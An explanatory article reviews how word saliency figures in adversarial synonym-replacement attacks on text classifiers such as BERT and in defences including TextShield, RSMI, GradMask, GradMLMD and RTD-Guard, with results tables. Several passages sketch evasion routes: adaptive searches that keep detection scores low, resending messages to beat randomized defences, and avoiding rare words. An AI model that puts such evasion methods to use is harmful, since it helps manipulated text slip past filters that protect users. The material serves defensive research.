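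Mozes and colleagues take these results as support for using saliency in automated attacks. The correlation with success supports this view, but saliency accounts for only about 7% of the variation in whether the human attacks succeeded. The workers also had to find a suitable replacement for each word, which saliency doesn't measure.

For the genetic and swarm attacks, the same study reports the position, frequency and sentiment of the changed words, but not their saliency. Sentiment is a poor substitute for saliency, because it barely differs between an attack that ranks words by importance and one that picks them at random. About 19.7% of the words replaced by the genetic algorithm, which picks words at random, appeared in a list of words with positive or negative sentiment, compared with 19.8% for TextFooler, which ranks them by importance.

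## How do defences use word saliency?

Defences use saliency to estimate which words an attacker has changed, or to detect from the pattern of saliencies whether anyone has changed the text. Developers can use it during training, by teaching the classifier to label a text correctly even when a mask or synonym replaces a salient word. They can also compute it for each incoming text, then mask the salient words, correct them, or pass their scores to a detector.

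### Do attackers change the salient words most?

Shen and colleagues, who designed the defence TextShield, derive a link between saliency and attacks from the way a gradient attack works. Let F be the probability of the label that the classifier gives the original text, e_i the embedding of word i, and L the attacker's loss, which falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label. In each round, the attacker shifts every embedding a little against the gradient of the loss:

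e_i′ = e_i − η · ∂L/∂e_i,

where η is the step size. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂e_i = (∂L/∂F) · (∂F/∂e_i).

The factor ∂L/∂F is the same for every word, and ∂F/∂e_i is the word's gradient saliency. The attacker therefore shifts each word's embedding in proportion to the word's saliency.

This treats embeddings as continuous, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In the attack they describe, the attacker picks the word whose embedding is nearest to the shifted one. If the shift is small, the nearest word is still the original. The word changes only if the shift goes more than halfway towards a neighbour. High saliency makes the shift longer, but the word also needs a neighbour that is close enough and in the right direction.

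PWWS and TextFooler take no gradient steps. They test replacements from a finite list, and the earlier linear estimate of the damage from one replacement can be written as

drop in F ≈ ‖∂F/∂e_i‖ × d × cos θ,

where d is the distance between the two words' embeddings and θ is the angle between the replacement's direction and the direction in which F falls fastest. Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.6, but its best synonym has d = 1 and cos θ = 0.1. Another has a saliency of 0.2, and its best synonym has d = 1 and cos θ = 0.8. Replacing the first lowers F by 0.06 and replacing the second lowers it by 0.16, so the attacker does better with the word that has a third of the saliency. Shen and colleagues' own definition of an attack also caps d at the same value for every word, so a salient word can't move further than the others.

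The derivation therefore supports only a tendency. This fits the relation-extraction measurements by Li, Chen and colleagues, in which the attacks favoured salient tokens but sometimes succeeded without changing the most salient ones.

### Saliency after the attack

The derivation is about the original text, but a defender has only the altered one. In the worked example for PWWS, the attack changed "a superb film" to "a superb flick", which changed the classifier's label from positive to negative. In the altered text, the probability of "negative" is 0.622, and masking "flick" lowers it to 0.119, so "flick" has a saliency of 0.503 for the new label. A defender who masks the most salient word in the altered text therefore masks the word the attacker inserted, even though "film", the word it replaced, had no saliency in the original text.

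Masking doesn't always work, because it can remove misleading evidence that the attacker added but can't restore evidence that the attacker removed. In the earlier example, either "gripping" or "brilliant" is enough to keep the review positive. If the attacker replaces both with synonyms to which the classifier gives no weight, the label changes, and masking the synonyms doesn't change it back.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *RTD-Guard* that a mismatch between attacker and defender severely weakens detectors that rank words by importance. The attacker ranks words by their importance for the true label, while the defender can only measure their importance for the label the classifier now predicts, which is wrong. With two labels, however, the mismatch makes no difference to a method that ignores the sign of the saliency. The two probabilities add up to one, so a word's saliency for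 "negative" is its saliency for "positive" with the sign reversed. The objection is stronger when there are more labels.

Several of these defences measure saliency with the plain gradient, which shows how sensitive the output is to changes at a position rather than how much the word there contributes. If a classifier adds up the word embeddings and multiplies the sum by a fixed list of weights, the gradient is the same at every position, so it can't distinguish "flick" from "superb". In networks like BERT, the gradient varies from word to word because each word's effect depends on its context.

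### Training on altered or masked texts

In their 2019 paper on PWWS, Ren and colleagues also test a defence. They used PWWS to make 4,000 adversarial examples from randomly chosen IMDB training reviews, then added increasing numbers of these to the 25,000 original training reviews. The adversarial examples made up at most about 14% of the enlarged set. Ren and colleagues report that the retrained word CNN was more accurate on unaltered test reviews, and that its accuracy on adversarial examples from several attacks kept improving as they added more.

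The paper shows these results only as charts, without exact figures. It also doesn't make clear whether the test examples were generated against the retrained network or reused from the attack on the old one. Reusing them would have made the test much easier, because PWWS's texts lie just across the old network's decision boundary, and retraining moves that boundary.

In this defence, saliency only affects which words PWWS replaces in the extra training texts. The network may learn from these texts that "laughable" can appear in a favourable review, but PWWS replaces so few words in each review that the network learns about very few synonyms from each example. Shen and colleagues point out that such training depends on the variety of the examples, which leaves the classifier vulnerable to attacks it was not trained on.

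Moon, Joty and colleagues used a larger version of this training for comparison in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023). For each combination of network and dataset, they attacked 10,000 training texts and added the altered texts that fooled the network, between 7,463 and 9,925 of them, to the training data. In most of their tests, this simple method resisted attacks better than several more elaborate ones.

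Their own defence, RSMI, uses saliency directly during training. For each training text, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every token's embedding and takes the gradient's length as the token's saliency:

saliency of token i = ‖∂L/∂e_i‖.

RSMI replaces the two to four most salient tokens with mask tokens and shifts the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss. The network learns to give the correct label despite both changes, so it must rely on the rest of the text. RSMI also adds random noise to the output of three or four inner layers, a form of randomised smoothing.

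### Masking salient words when a text arrives

RSMI masks salient tokens again when it classifies a new text. The true label is now unknown, so it computes the gradients for the predicted label. It masks the most salient tokens and runs the network five times, each time with fresh noise. If the five answers agree strongly enough to pass a statistical test, the majority label is final. With the published settings, the test appears to require all five to agree.

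If the predictions in the first vote don't agree, RSMI makes 50 masked copies of the text and takes another vote. In each copy, it masks a few positions chosen at random from a longer list of salient tokens. Moon and colleagues expect adversarial texts to produce less agreement than ordinary ones, so most ordinary texts should need only the first vote.

They also compare masking with an average over possible words. If m is the text with one masked position, the rules of probability give

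P(y | m) = Σ_v P(y | m, v) · P(v | m),

where v runs over the words that could fill the gap. If the likely words are mostly synonyms of the original, masking has an effect similar to averaging the classifier's answers over those synonyms, without a synonym list. The equation is exact for a consistent set of probabilities, but a trained network may only approximate it. The likely words also need not be synonyms, since "a ___ film" fits "dull" as well as "superb".

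Moon and colleagues tested whether saliency is a good way to choose which tokens to mask. They removed the noise layers and the two-stage vote, then compared a network that masks the most salient tokens with one trained and run on randomly masked texts. The random version averages its prediction over several masked copies. The table gives the attack success rate, so lower is better for the defender.

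| Masked tokens | Most salient | Random, 1 copy | Random, 10 copies | Random, 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.55% | 86.65% | 99.68% | 100% |
| 2 | 83.12% | 76.57% | 93.11% | 96.27% |
| 3 | 90.81% | 70.05% | 90.08% | 92.76% |
| 4 | 81.34% | 65.34% | 79.74% | 82.64% |
| 5 | 80.72% | 68.35% | 90.70% | 96.26% |

Random masking beat saliency in every row with a single copy, by 7 to 21 points, but lost in every row with 50 copies, by 1 to 16 points. Moon and colleagues explain that a single random mask mostly disrupts the attacker's search, because the classifier's output changes from one query to the next and the attacker can't tell whether a replacement caused the change. Averaging over many copies removes this variation and most of the apparent protection. This explanation is plausible and suggests that an attacker could defeat the single-copy version by repeating each query and averaging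 the results.

Random masks probably do little else, because they usually miss the altered words. In a 200-word review with 10 replaced words, four random masks would cover at least one of them only about 19% of the time. Saliency-guided masks should find altered words much more often, yet their lead over 50 randomly masked copies was under 4 points in three of the five rows. Masking alone was also a weak defence, since attacks on the saliency-guided version still succeeded at least 80% of the time.

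In the full RSMI system, masking words at inference adds to the protection from training and noise. On IMDB, an undefended BERT correctly classified an average of 11.3% of reviews under three attacks. RSMI's training and noise raised the average to 50.1%, and masking at inference raised it further to 65.1%. On AG's News, masking at inference added only about 4 percentage points for BERT and 5 for RoBERTa. Some of these gains may come from the random choice of positions in the second vote rather than from saliency.

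Masking more tokens also slightly lowers accuracy on unaltered texts. In one test, using four masks instead of two lowered the attack success rate from 24.2% to 21.0% and the accuracy on unaltered texts from 92.7% to 92.1%. RSMI takes about 3.5 times as long as an ordinary classifier to label a text, partly because it has to compute gradients.

### Correcting salient words

TextShield tries to undo the attack instead of hiding the altered words. It first runs a detector, and a text that passes keeps its original label. If the detector flags the text, a corrector computes each word's plain gradient score R_i for the predicted label, ignoring the sign. It treats a word as suspect if

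R_i > β · (R_max − R_min) + R_min,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest scores and β sets the threshold. If the scores run from 0.1 to 0.6 and β is 0.4, every word scoring above 0.3 is suspect. The corrector replaces each suspect with its most frequent synonym, and the classifier labels the new text.

A salient word's most frequent synonym is often a good guess at the original word, because attackers tend to replace common words with rarer ones. For instance, a defence that substitutes the most frequent synonym could turn "laughable" back into "funny". But it may also replace salient words that the attacker never changed, and it doesn't check whether the new word fits the context.

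A β of 0.4 worked best on AG's News. According to the formula, a β near 0 makes almost every word suspect and a β of 1 makes none suspect. The paper's appendix describes the reverse. Accuracy fell most at high values of β, so if the formula is right, correcting too few words reduced accuracy more than correcting too many.

Shen and colleagues also tried choosing which words to replace without using saliency. Across four attacks, accuracy on adversarial texts was 13 to 16 points lower than with saliency when the corrector replaced only verbs, 9 to 13 points lower with only nouns, and 7 to 11 points lower with rare words. Saliency worked best, but the crude grammatical rule of replacing both nouns and verbs came fairly close, with accuracy 6 to 7 points lower.

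### Detecting an attack from the pattern of saliencies

TextShield's detector has four parts, each of which measures saliency differently. One uses the plain gradient and another uses integrated gradients. A third uses guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive gradients, which support the prediction. The fourth uses layerwise relevance propagation, which traces the prediction back through the network's connections and compares the text with a neutral input.

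Each of the four parts produces a list with one score per token for the predicted label. A small LSTM processes each list in order, and a small combiner network merges the four results into one decision. Because these networks receive only the scores, not the words, they can learn that an odd pattern of saliencies suggests an attack, but they can't use the fact that "taradiddle" is a strange word for a film review.

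To train the detector, Shen and colleagues generated 2,000 successful adversarial texts for each label and mixed them with the same number of ordinary texts. For AG's News, which has four labels, this made 16,000 texts, and they used 70% of them for training. In their main tests, they left the attack being tested out of the training data, so the detector tested on a genetic algorithm had been trained on PWWS, TextFooler and a variant of the genetic algorithm. This is a fairer test than training and testing on the same attack, though all four attacks replace words with similar ones.

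The detector reads at most 128 tokens. IMDB reviews are often longer than 200 words, so the detector may miss replacements near the end unless the victim classifier cuts off the text at the same point.

Shen and colleagues tested TextShield with a word CNN on AG's News and found that removing any one of its four parts reduced accuracy on adversarial texts. Removing the plain-gradient part caused the largest drop, an average of 7.6 points over four attacks. They rank the other three parts by importance, but the average drops from removing each one are almost equal, between 4.6 and 4.8 points. Removing all four parts reduced accuracy by 30 to 40 points.

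All four parts need access to the network's parameters. On one graphics card, the detector took about 60 milliseconds, compared with 20 to 30 for BERT's prediction.

### Detecting an attack by removing words

A defender can also detect adversarial texts by deleting words, as in WDR, which Mosca and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to Zhu and colleagues, WDR deletes each word in turn, records the change in the victim classifier's confidence, and passes the list of changes to a second classifier trained to tell adversarial texts from ordinary ones. The list is essentially the deletion saliency of every word in the received text. WDR needs no gradients, but it sends the victim one extra query per word, or about 200 for a 200-word review.

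The model's output tends to change sharply when a word is removed from an adversarial text, because most such texts lie close to the decision boundary. Removing "flick" from "a superb flick" turns the label back to positive, whereas removing any single word from "a superb film" leaves the label unchanged. Some unaltered texts are just as fragile, though. In the earlier example "a dull plot but superb acting", blanking out "superb" changes the label. A detector therefore has to use the whole list of output changes, and it will probably still raise false alarms on short or mixed reviews.

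GradMask, a 2022 detector by three of the RSMI researchers, uses gradients to find the most salient tokens, masks them together, and measures how much the classifier's confidence in its label changes. A large change suggests an attack. GradMask doesn't have to test every word, but it needs access to the network's parameters.

GradMask's performance also seems to depend on the victim classifier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found it much weaker with CNNs and LSTMs than with BERT (*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, 2025). They suggest that the older networks are less confident initially, so masking shifts their confidence too little to separate altered texts from ordinary ones. They also argue that masking many words at once damages ordinary texts as well as adversarial ones.

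### Skipping the words that do not matter

Zhang and colleagues combine removal with reconstruction. Their first detector, MLMD, masks each word in turn and asks a masked language model, a network trained to fill in hidden words, for its three best guesses. A text of n words produces 3n reconstructed texts, and MLMD calculates the share of them that receive a different label:

D(x) = (number of reconstructed texts whose label differs from that of x) / 3n.

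It flags the text if D is above a threshold that the developers set using known adversarial and ordinary texts. The idea is that an adversarial text is unlike normal language, so plausible guesses move it back towards normal language and the correct label. The guesses should rarely change the label of an ordinary text.

This takes a lot of computation, since a 200-word review needs 200 queries to the language model and 600 to the victim classifier. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined how many words the detector could skip. They first ran the full procedure, then removed every word for which no more than γ of the three reconstructions had changed the label. The table shows the results for texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT on AG's News.

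| γ | Share of words skipped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45.8% |
| 1 | 69.9% |
| 2 | 85.4% |
| 3 | 100% |

Skipping words at γ = 0 can't affect D, because no reconstruction of those words changed the label. At γ = 1, the scores of adversarial texts stayed similar, but at γ = 2 they fell towards those of ordinary texts. Zhang and colleagues chose γ = 1, which lowered the F1 score by at most 0.9% across all their combinations of datasets, classifiers and attacks. The F1 score combines the share of adversarial texts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

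The table also shows that the adversarial texts were fragile. For about 54% of their words, at least one of the three guesses changed the label. In Jin and colleagues' tests, TextFooler altered only 22% of the words in AG's News texts, so many of the words that exposed the attack were probably unaltered. This kind of detector can therefore succeed without locating the altered words.

In practice, a developer can't choose words this way, because it requires running the full procedure first. GradMLMD instead ranks the words by the length of the loss gradient, as RSMI does, and tests only the top 30%. For a 200-word review, that means 60 queries to the language model and 180 to the victim classifier.

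On average, 86% of the words that GradMLMD skipped were ones that the first analysis had also found unnecessary. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because about 70% or more of all the words were unnecessary. Compared with skipping words at random, using gradients reduced the share of mistakes from at most roughly 30% to 14%.

The mistakes did little harm. GradMLMD's F1 score was usually within half a point of MLMD's, and clearly lower in only 5 of 48 combinations. This may be partly because the detector needs only some of the useful words. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of words MLMD masked, without using gradients, the F1 score rose quickly until about 50% of the words were masked, then slowly. Gradients therefore seem to save queries mainly by reducing the share of words that must be masked from about half to under a third.

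Reconstruction, which fills in the masked words and does not depend on saliency, contributed more to accurate detection. When Zhang and colleagues left the masks in place, GradMLMD's F1 score fell by 1 to 8 points in all 16 combinations they tested. Adding reconstruction to GradMask raised its F1 score in the same 16 combinations, by up to 9 points.

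## How well do saliency-based defences hold up against different attacks?

A defence can measure saliency in the clean text or in the text it receives, and the choice affects which attacks it can stop. Suppose a developer trains the classifier to work without the most salient words of "a superb film". This protects "superb" but leaves "film", whose saliency is zero, open to attack. If an attacker replaces "film" with "flick", a defender who measures the received text finds "flick", which has a saliency of 0.503 for the wrong label.

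An attack that changes words of low saliency can therefore still leave salient words in the text. TextShield, GradMask, WDR and GradMLMD all examine the text they receive, as does RSMI after training.

Saliency measured on the received text can also miss words that an attacker inserted. Two such words can be redundant, as "gripping" and "brilliant" were. If either is enough to make the classifier label a review negative and the other adds nothing, masking just one leaves the probability unchanged. Each word then has a saliency of zero, and a detector that removes one word at a time misses both. Masking several words together would work only if the group included both, and the detector can't use their saliency to find them.

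Standard attacks rarely produce such a text because they stop when the label changes, and the first inserted word would change it here. To produce one, the attacker has to deliberately continue past that point or rewrite much of the text at once.

### Detection scores by attack

Shen and colleagues tested TextShield's detector on two genetic attacks, which don't rank words by saliency, as well as on PWWS and TextFooler. The victim classifier was BERT, and the detector had not trained on the attack being tested. Each cell gives the F1 scores on AG's News, IMDB and Yelp.

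| Attack | TextShield's detector | WDR |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.1, 96.6, 97.5 | 94.0, 95.0, 95.9 |
| PWWS | 92.2, 92.7, 91.8 | 90.1, 89.2, 89.2 |
| Genetic algorithm | 92.9, 91.8, 91.2 | 88.4, 88.0, 87.2 |
| Improved genetic algorithm | 89.9, 92.0, 91.0 | 85.7, 87.5, 87.1 |

TextShield averages 91.5 against the genetic attacks and 92.2 against PWWS, so attackers gained very little by not ranking words by saliency. This is the best available evidence that a saliency-based detector can catch attacks that don't use saliency to choose words.

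The evidence has two weaknesses. The detector tested on one genetic attack had been trained on the other, which is similar, and many of the words that the genetic attacks changed may have been salient anyway.

TextShield's corrector also restored most of the labels. BERT alone correctly labelled 40.0% of the IMDB reviews altered by the genetic algorithm, and TextShield raised this to 90.5%. But TextShield lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.3% to 88.3%. It was therefore more accurate on altered reviews than on unaltered ones, perhaps because the attack started only from reviews that BERT had labelled correctly.

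On AG's News, TextShield's accuracy was 63.0% against BERT-Attack, compared with 89.5% to 90.2% against the other four attacks, even though this time the training data included BERT-Attack examples. The difference was smaller on Yahoo! Answers, where accuracy was 64.2% against BERT-Attack and 64.5% to 70.5% against the others.

BERT-Attack's replacements are a more likely cause of the failure than low saliency. The attack ranks words by importance, so the words it changes are unlikely to have low saliency. But it replaces them with words that a language model rates as likely in context, whether or not they are synonyms, so the corrector, which substitutes the most frequent synonym, may not restore the original word. The paper reports only the final accuracy for this attack, so we can't tell whether the detector or the corrector failed.

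The detector's scores also fell when attackers did more than replace words. Its F1 score was 80.3 to 80.9 against PAWS, which paraphrases text by scrambling words, 76.9 to 81.4 against T3, another sentence-level attack, and about 85 against an attack that swaps characters for lookalikes. If half the test texts were altered, a detector that flagged every text would score 66.7, so a score in the high seventies is much weaker than it sounds. WDR did worse than TextShield on all three attacks.

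### How much the victim and the test set matter

The choice of victim classifier can affect detection more than the choice of attack. Zhang and colleagues tested several detectors on AG's News against four attacks. Two replace words, TextBugger changes both words and characters, and DeepWordBug changes only characters. The table shows the detectors' F1 scores.

| Victim and detector | PWWS | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
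|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, GradMLMD | 96.2 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| BERT, WDR | 95.9 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 90.3 |
| BERT, GradMask | 95.5 | 96.9 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| CNN, GradMLMD | 96.1 | 97.2 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| CNN, WDR | 91.1 | 93.7 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| CNN, GradMask | 83.6 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 75.7 |

GradMask's average F1 score fell by about 13 points when the victim was a CNN instead of BERT, while GradMLMD's barely changed.

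GradMLMD was less accurate on short texts. Against TextFooler, it correctly classified 83% to 87% of film-review snippets as altered or unaltered, depending on the victim model, compared with 96% to 99% of AG's News texts. This is probably because a snippet may contain only one or two words that support its label, so changing one of them can flip the label of an unaltered snippet too.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. For WDR detecting PWWS attacks on a BERT model trained on AG's News, Shen and colleagues list an F1 score of 90.1, which they took from the original WDR paper. Zhang and colleagues measured 95.9, and Zhu and colleagues measured 92.6. These scores for the same detector on nominally the same task differ by almost six points, more than the gap between many competing detectors.

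### Looking for words that seem out of place

RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in March 2026, chooses which words to mask without using their saliency. It uses the discriminator from ELECTRA, a 2020 language model. During ELECTRA's training, a generator network replaces about 15% of the tokens in a text with plausible guesses, and the discriminator network learns to tell the replacements from the original tokens. A synonym attack also puts replacements into an otherwise normal text, so Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator without further training.

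For each token in the received text x, the discriminator estimates the probability that it is a replacement. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, which gives a second text x^m, and sends both texts to the victim classifier. If c is the label that the classifier predicts for x, the detection score is

[P(c | x) − P(c | x^m)]².

RTD-Guard flags the text if the score is above 0.09, meaning the probability has changed by more than 0.3 in either direction. This second step measures the saliency of five words at once, so RTD-Guard relies on saliency to decide whether to flag a text, though not to choose the words.

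In one example, an attacker changed "fraud squad chief" in a news item to "hoax battalion leiter". This changed BERT's label from science and technology to world news, which BERT gave a probability of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion", part of "leiter", and an unaltered "chief" elsewhere in the item. BERT then gave science and technology a probability of 0.96, so the probability of world news fell by at least 0.50 and the score was at least 0.25.

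The detector doesn't need to find every altered word. In a sports item with 11 replaced words, it masked five and left others, such as "gold decorating" for "gold medal", yet the probability of "sports" still returned to 0.98. But like other forms of masking, the method can't restore evidence the attacker removed, even if it finds the replacements.

RTD-Guard needs two queries to the victim model and no access to its parameters. It processed 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, while GradMask took 168 seconds and WDR took 384. RTD-Guard also needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text, and Zhu and colleagues caution that it doesn't yet work reliably across languages.

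### Two objections to saliency

Zhu and colleagues argue that saliency should be a poor guide to altered words, partly because the defender sees the wrong label. This can hide an altered word when there are more than two labels.

Suppose a sports item has been altered so that the classifier labels it science:

| Text | P(sports) | P(world) | P(science) | Saliency for science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
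| As received | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | – |
| Word A masked | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Word B masked | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Masking A restores the correct label, but A has no saliency for the predicted one. The defender would rank B first.

This can happen, but computing saliency for the wrong label also helps the defender find the words that the attacker inserted. Many of those words, such as "flick", support the wrong label, and saliency for that label measures this support directly. The words that were salient for the true label in the original text may no longer be there.

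The other objection is that the most salient words in ordinary texts are usually the ones that carry the meaning. In the unaltered snippet "a dull plot but superb acting", masking "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.30. The resulting detection score of 0.25 is well above RTD-Guard's threshold, so a detector that used this threshold but masked the most salient word would raise a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues argue that the least natural words in an ordinary text tend to be names, rare terms or connecting words, which a classifier often doesn't need.

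They tested both methods on BERT. The table shows the results on AG's News as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered text a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 50%. BAE takes its replacements from a language model, and TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on grammar and fluency.

| Attack | RTD-Guard | RTD-Guard with a small discriminator | WDR | GradMask |
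|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98.4 | 97.7 | 97.2 | 96.4 |
| PWWS | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 95.6 |
| BAE | 97.8 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 94.5 |
| TF-adj | 97.5 | 95.1 | 96.3 | 93.7 |

RTD-Guard's AUC is 2.0 to 3.8 points higher than GradMask's, which is a useful improvement. For TextFooler, it cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.6% to 1.6%. But Zhu and colleagues' claim that the change of label "severely degrades" detection based on word importance is too strong, because GradMask still has an AUC of 94 to 96.

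Part of the lead also comes from the size of the discriminator, which has 335 million parameters in the main version. A version with 14 million parameters leads GradMask by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, and WDR, which relies on deletion saliency, does better than this smaller version on BAE and TF-adj.

If the wrong label were the main problem, GradMask should fall further behind on datasets with more labels. Its average deficit was 3.0 points on AG's News, which has four labels, and 2.1 on IMDB and 0.9 on Yelp, which have two each. This fits the objection, but the deficit differs more between IMDB and Yelp than between IMDB and AG's News, so the number of labels may not be the cause.

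The evidence for the clean-word objection is stronger. When Zhu and colleagues masked more tokens, GradMask's F1 score fell notably, mainly because it raised more false alarms on ordinary texts, while RTD-Guard's score stayed the same or improved. They show these results only in charts, but the settings they chose are consistent with them. GradMask worked best when it masked one token against three of the attacks and two tokens against TF-adj, whereas RTD-Guard masks five. This limits GradMask against an attacker who changes many words.

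How the detector removed the words it had chosen made little difference. The AUC on AG's News varied by at most 1.3 points between deleting the words, replacing them with the unknown-word token and filling the gaps with a language model. Zhang and colleagues found a larger benefit from filling the gaps, but their detector counts label changes instead of measuring confidence.

### What the test sets leave out

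The attacks in Zhu and colleagues' tests provide little evidence about words of low saliency. TextFooler and PWWS rank words by importance, and TF-adj uses TextFooler's ranking. BAE's usual implementation also ranks words this way, although the RTD-Guard paper doesn't describe that step. All four attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests also begin by identifying the important words or parts of a text.

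Attacks that rank words by importance sometimes change words of low saliency, so the test sets probably contain some examples of this. Researchers could measure each changed word's saliency in the clean text, then compare detection rates for texts with and without changes to the most salient words. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

The RTD-Guard tests also leave a gap for short texts. The median length was 44 words for AG's News, 161 for IMDB and 152 for Yelp. Masking five tokens hides roughly a tenth of a typical news item, but it would hide about a quarter of a 20-word snippet and might change the predicted label of many snippets that hadn't been attacked.

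The tests also allow many false alarms. When set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered AG's News texts, RTD-Guard caught 98.1% of the texts altered by PWWS, and GradMask caught 90.9%. If one message in a thousand were altered, either detector would flag about 100 unaltered messages for every altered one it caught.

Most importantly, the attackers didn't know about the detectors. Zhu and colleagues used a benchmark that another group published in 2022, with examples made to fool an undefended BERT. Such examples usually lie close to the decision boundary. BERT gives the wrong label a probability of only 0.54, 0.63 and 0.72 in the three examples that Zhu and colleagues print. Their detector relies on altered texts being fragile in this way. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that TextFooler is easy to detect because its texts stay close to the boundary.

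An attacker could remove much of this fragility by replacing more words. Suppose the classifier from the "superb film" example is given a longer review, in which the attacker can replace several neutral words with words as damaging as "flick", each with a weight of −2.5. Suppose also that the detector always finds the altered words first.

| Words replaced | P(negative) | P(negative), one masked | P(negative), five masked |
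|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.622 | 0.119 |
| 4 | above 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.119 |
| 8 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.996 |

After two replacements, masking one word no longer restores the correct label, and after four, it barely changes the model's confidence. Masking five words together still exposes the attack after four replacements, but not after eight. Eight words are about 5% of a typical IMDB review, which is similar to the share PWWS changes in some tests, though few reviews would contain eight words whose replacement does this much damage. None of these detector studies reports a test with high-confidence examples, which would show how often real texts allow such an attack.

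### Attacks on the defended system

An adaptive attack includes the defence in its search. Against a detector, the attacker would look for a text that changes the label and keeps the detection score low. Zhang and colleagues discuss such attacks but don't test them. They argue that their language model moves a text back towards normal language, where the classifier is usually right, so an attacker would struggle to find an altered text that keeps its wrong label after this step.

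The table above suggests a way around this. GradMLMD reconstructs one word at a time and counts how often the label changes. With two damaging replacements, restoring either original word alone leaves the label negative, so those reconstructions add nothing to the detection score. The search would still take many queries. For a 44-word news item, GradMLMD tests 14 words with three guesses each, so checking 1,000 candidate texts would take 42,000 queries to the classifier. An attacker with their own copy of the system could run these more easily than one who pays for each query.

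Of these studies, Moon and colleagues' evaluation of RSMI comes closest to an adaptive test. They ran each attack against the defended classifier, so the attacker could see how each replacement affected it. The table shows accuracy under attack for the ordinary classifier, then for RSMI, on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Classifier and dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 5.9% → 56.4% | 0.6% → 58.7% | 27.3% → 80.2% |
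| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.5% → 73.4% | 1.1% → 76.2% | 22.6% → 83.0% |
| BERT, AG's News | 16.8% → 63.2% | 34.0% → 76.1% | 81.0% → 86.1% |
| RoBERTa, AG's News | 23.9% → 74.1% | 49.3% → 81.9% | 80.0% → 88.6% |

RSMI helped in every case, although BAE was so weak on AG's News that there was little to defend against. On IMDB, TextFooler still changed 39% of the defended BERT's correct predictions, so masking the salient words did not block every way of attacking the model. TextFooler needed an average of 1,651 queries per review with the defence, compared with 440 without it.

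RSMI's second vote normally returns only the majority label, which would prevent TextFooler and PWWS from ranking the words. To avoid overstating RSMI's robustness, Moon and colleagues instead averaged the scores of the masked copies in these tests and let the attacker see the result. With ordinary majority voting, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 56.4% to 77.2% for BERT on IMDB, and from 63.2% to 85.4% on AG's News. Much of this extra protection would probably disappear against an attack that needs only labels.

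RSMI also made larger networks more robust. Under TextFooler on IMDB, RoBERTa-Large had an accuracy of 87.4% with RSMI, 66 points higher than without it. The largest network tested, a language model called T5-Large with 770 million parameters, had an accuracy of 62.9%, a gain of 35 points. These results are from 2023 and don't show how well the defence would work with the much larger models now in use.

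RSMI's randomness creates a different problem. Moon and colleagues took altered texts that had fooled the system and classified them again 1,000 times. In each run, RSMI labelled most of them correctly, so some of the attacks' recorded successes were partly luck. But a spammer can send the same message repeatedly. If a text has a 20% chance of getting through each time, and the chances are independent, at least one of ten copies will get through about 89% of the time.

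TextFooler, PWWS and BAE were not designed to defeat RSMI. An attacker who knew how it worked could look for replacements that still change the label when RSMI masks the most salient words. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the method could lead to attacks aimed at it. Their mathematical guarantee covers only small changes to the embeddings, and they have no proof that a synonym replacement stays within that range.

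## Which defences work without looking for salient words?

Some detectors look for rare or unusual words. Some developers train the classifier to treat synonyms alike, and certified defences cover every word of a text at once. None of these methods requires identifying the words the classifier relies on, but each depends on some other feature of the attack, often where the attacker finds replacement words.

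### Looking for unusual words

FGWS, a detector that Mozes and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces each rare word in a text with its most frequent synonym. It flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original label then drops sharply. For example, when PWWS changes "story" to "taradiddle", FGWS can change it back regardless of the word's saliency.

PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet synonyms for every sense of a word, so many are rare. BAE uses words that a language model gives a high probability in context, and these are often common. Zhu and colleagues measured the difference in 2026 and also tested two other detectors that ignore saliency. The table shows the AUC on AG's News.

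| Attack | FGWS | Perplexity | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 91.0 | 86.9 | 95.6 |
| TextFooler | 84.2 | 88.6 | 97.1 |
| TF-adj | 72.9 | 65.9 | 95.4 |
| BAE | 71.6 | 66.3 | 95.3 |

On IMDB and Yelp, FGWS scored about 91 against PWWS but only 70 to 71 against BAE. It also does poorly against genetic attacks. On AG's News, Shen and colleagues report F1 scores of 88.4 against PWWS but only 68.6 and 70.3 against two genetic algorithms, barely above the 66.7 that flagging every text would score. An attacker who knows about FGWS can avoid rare replacement words, but then has fewer words to choose from.

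The perplexity detector measures how poorly GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicts the text. It can catch clumsy wording but does badly against TF-adj and BAE, whose replacement words fit the sentence better. On IMDB, it scored only 69.5 even against PWWS, perhaps because a few odd words hardly affect the average over a long review.

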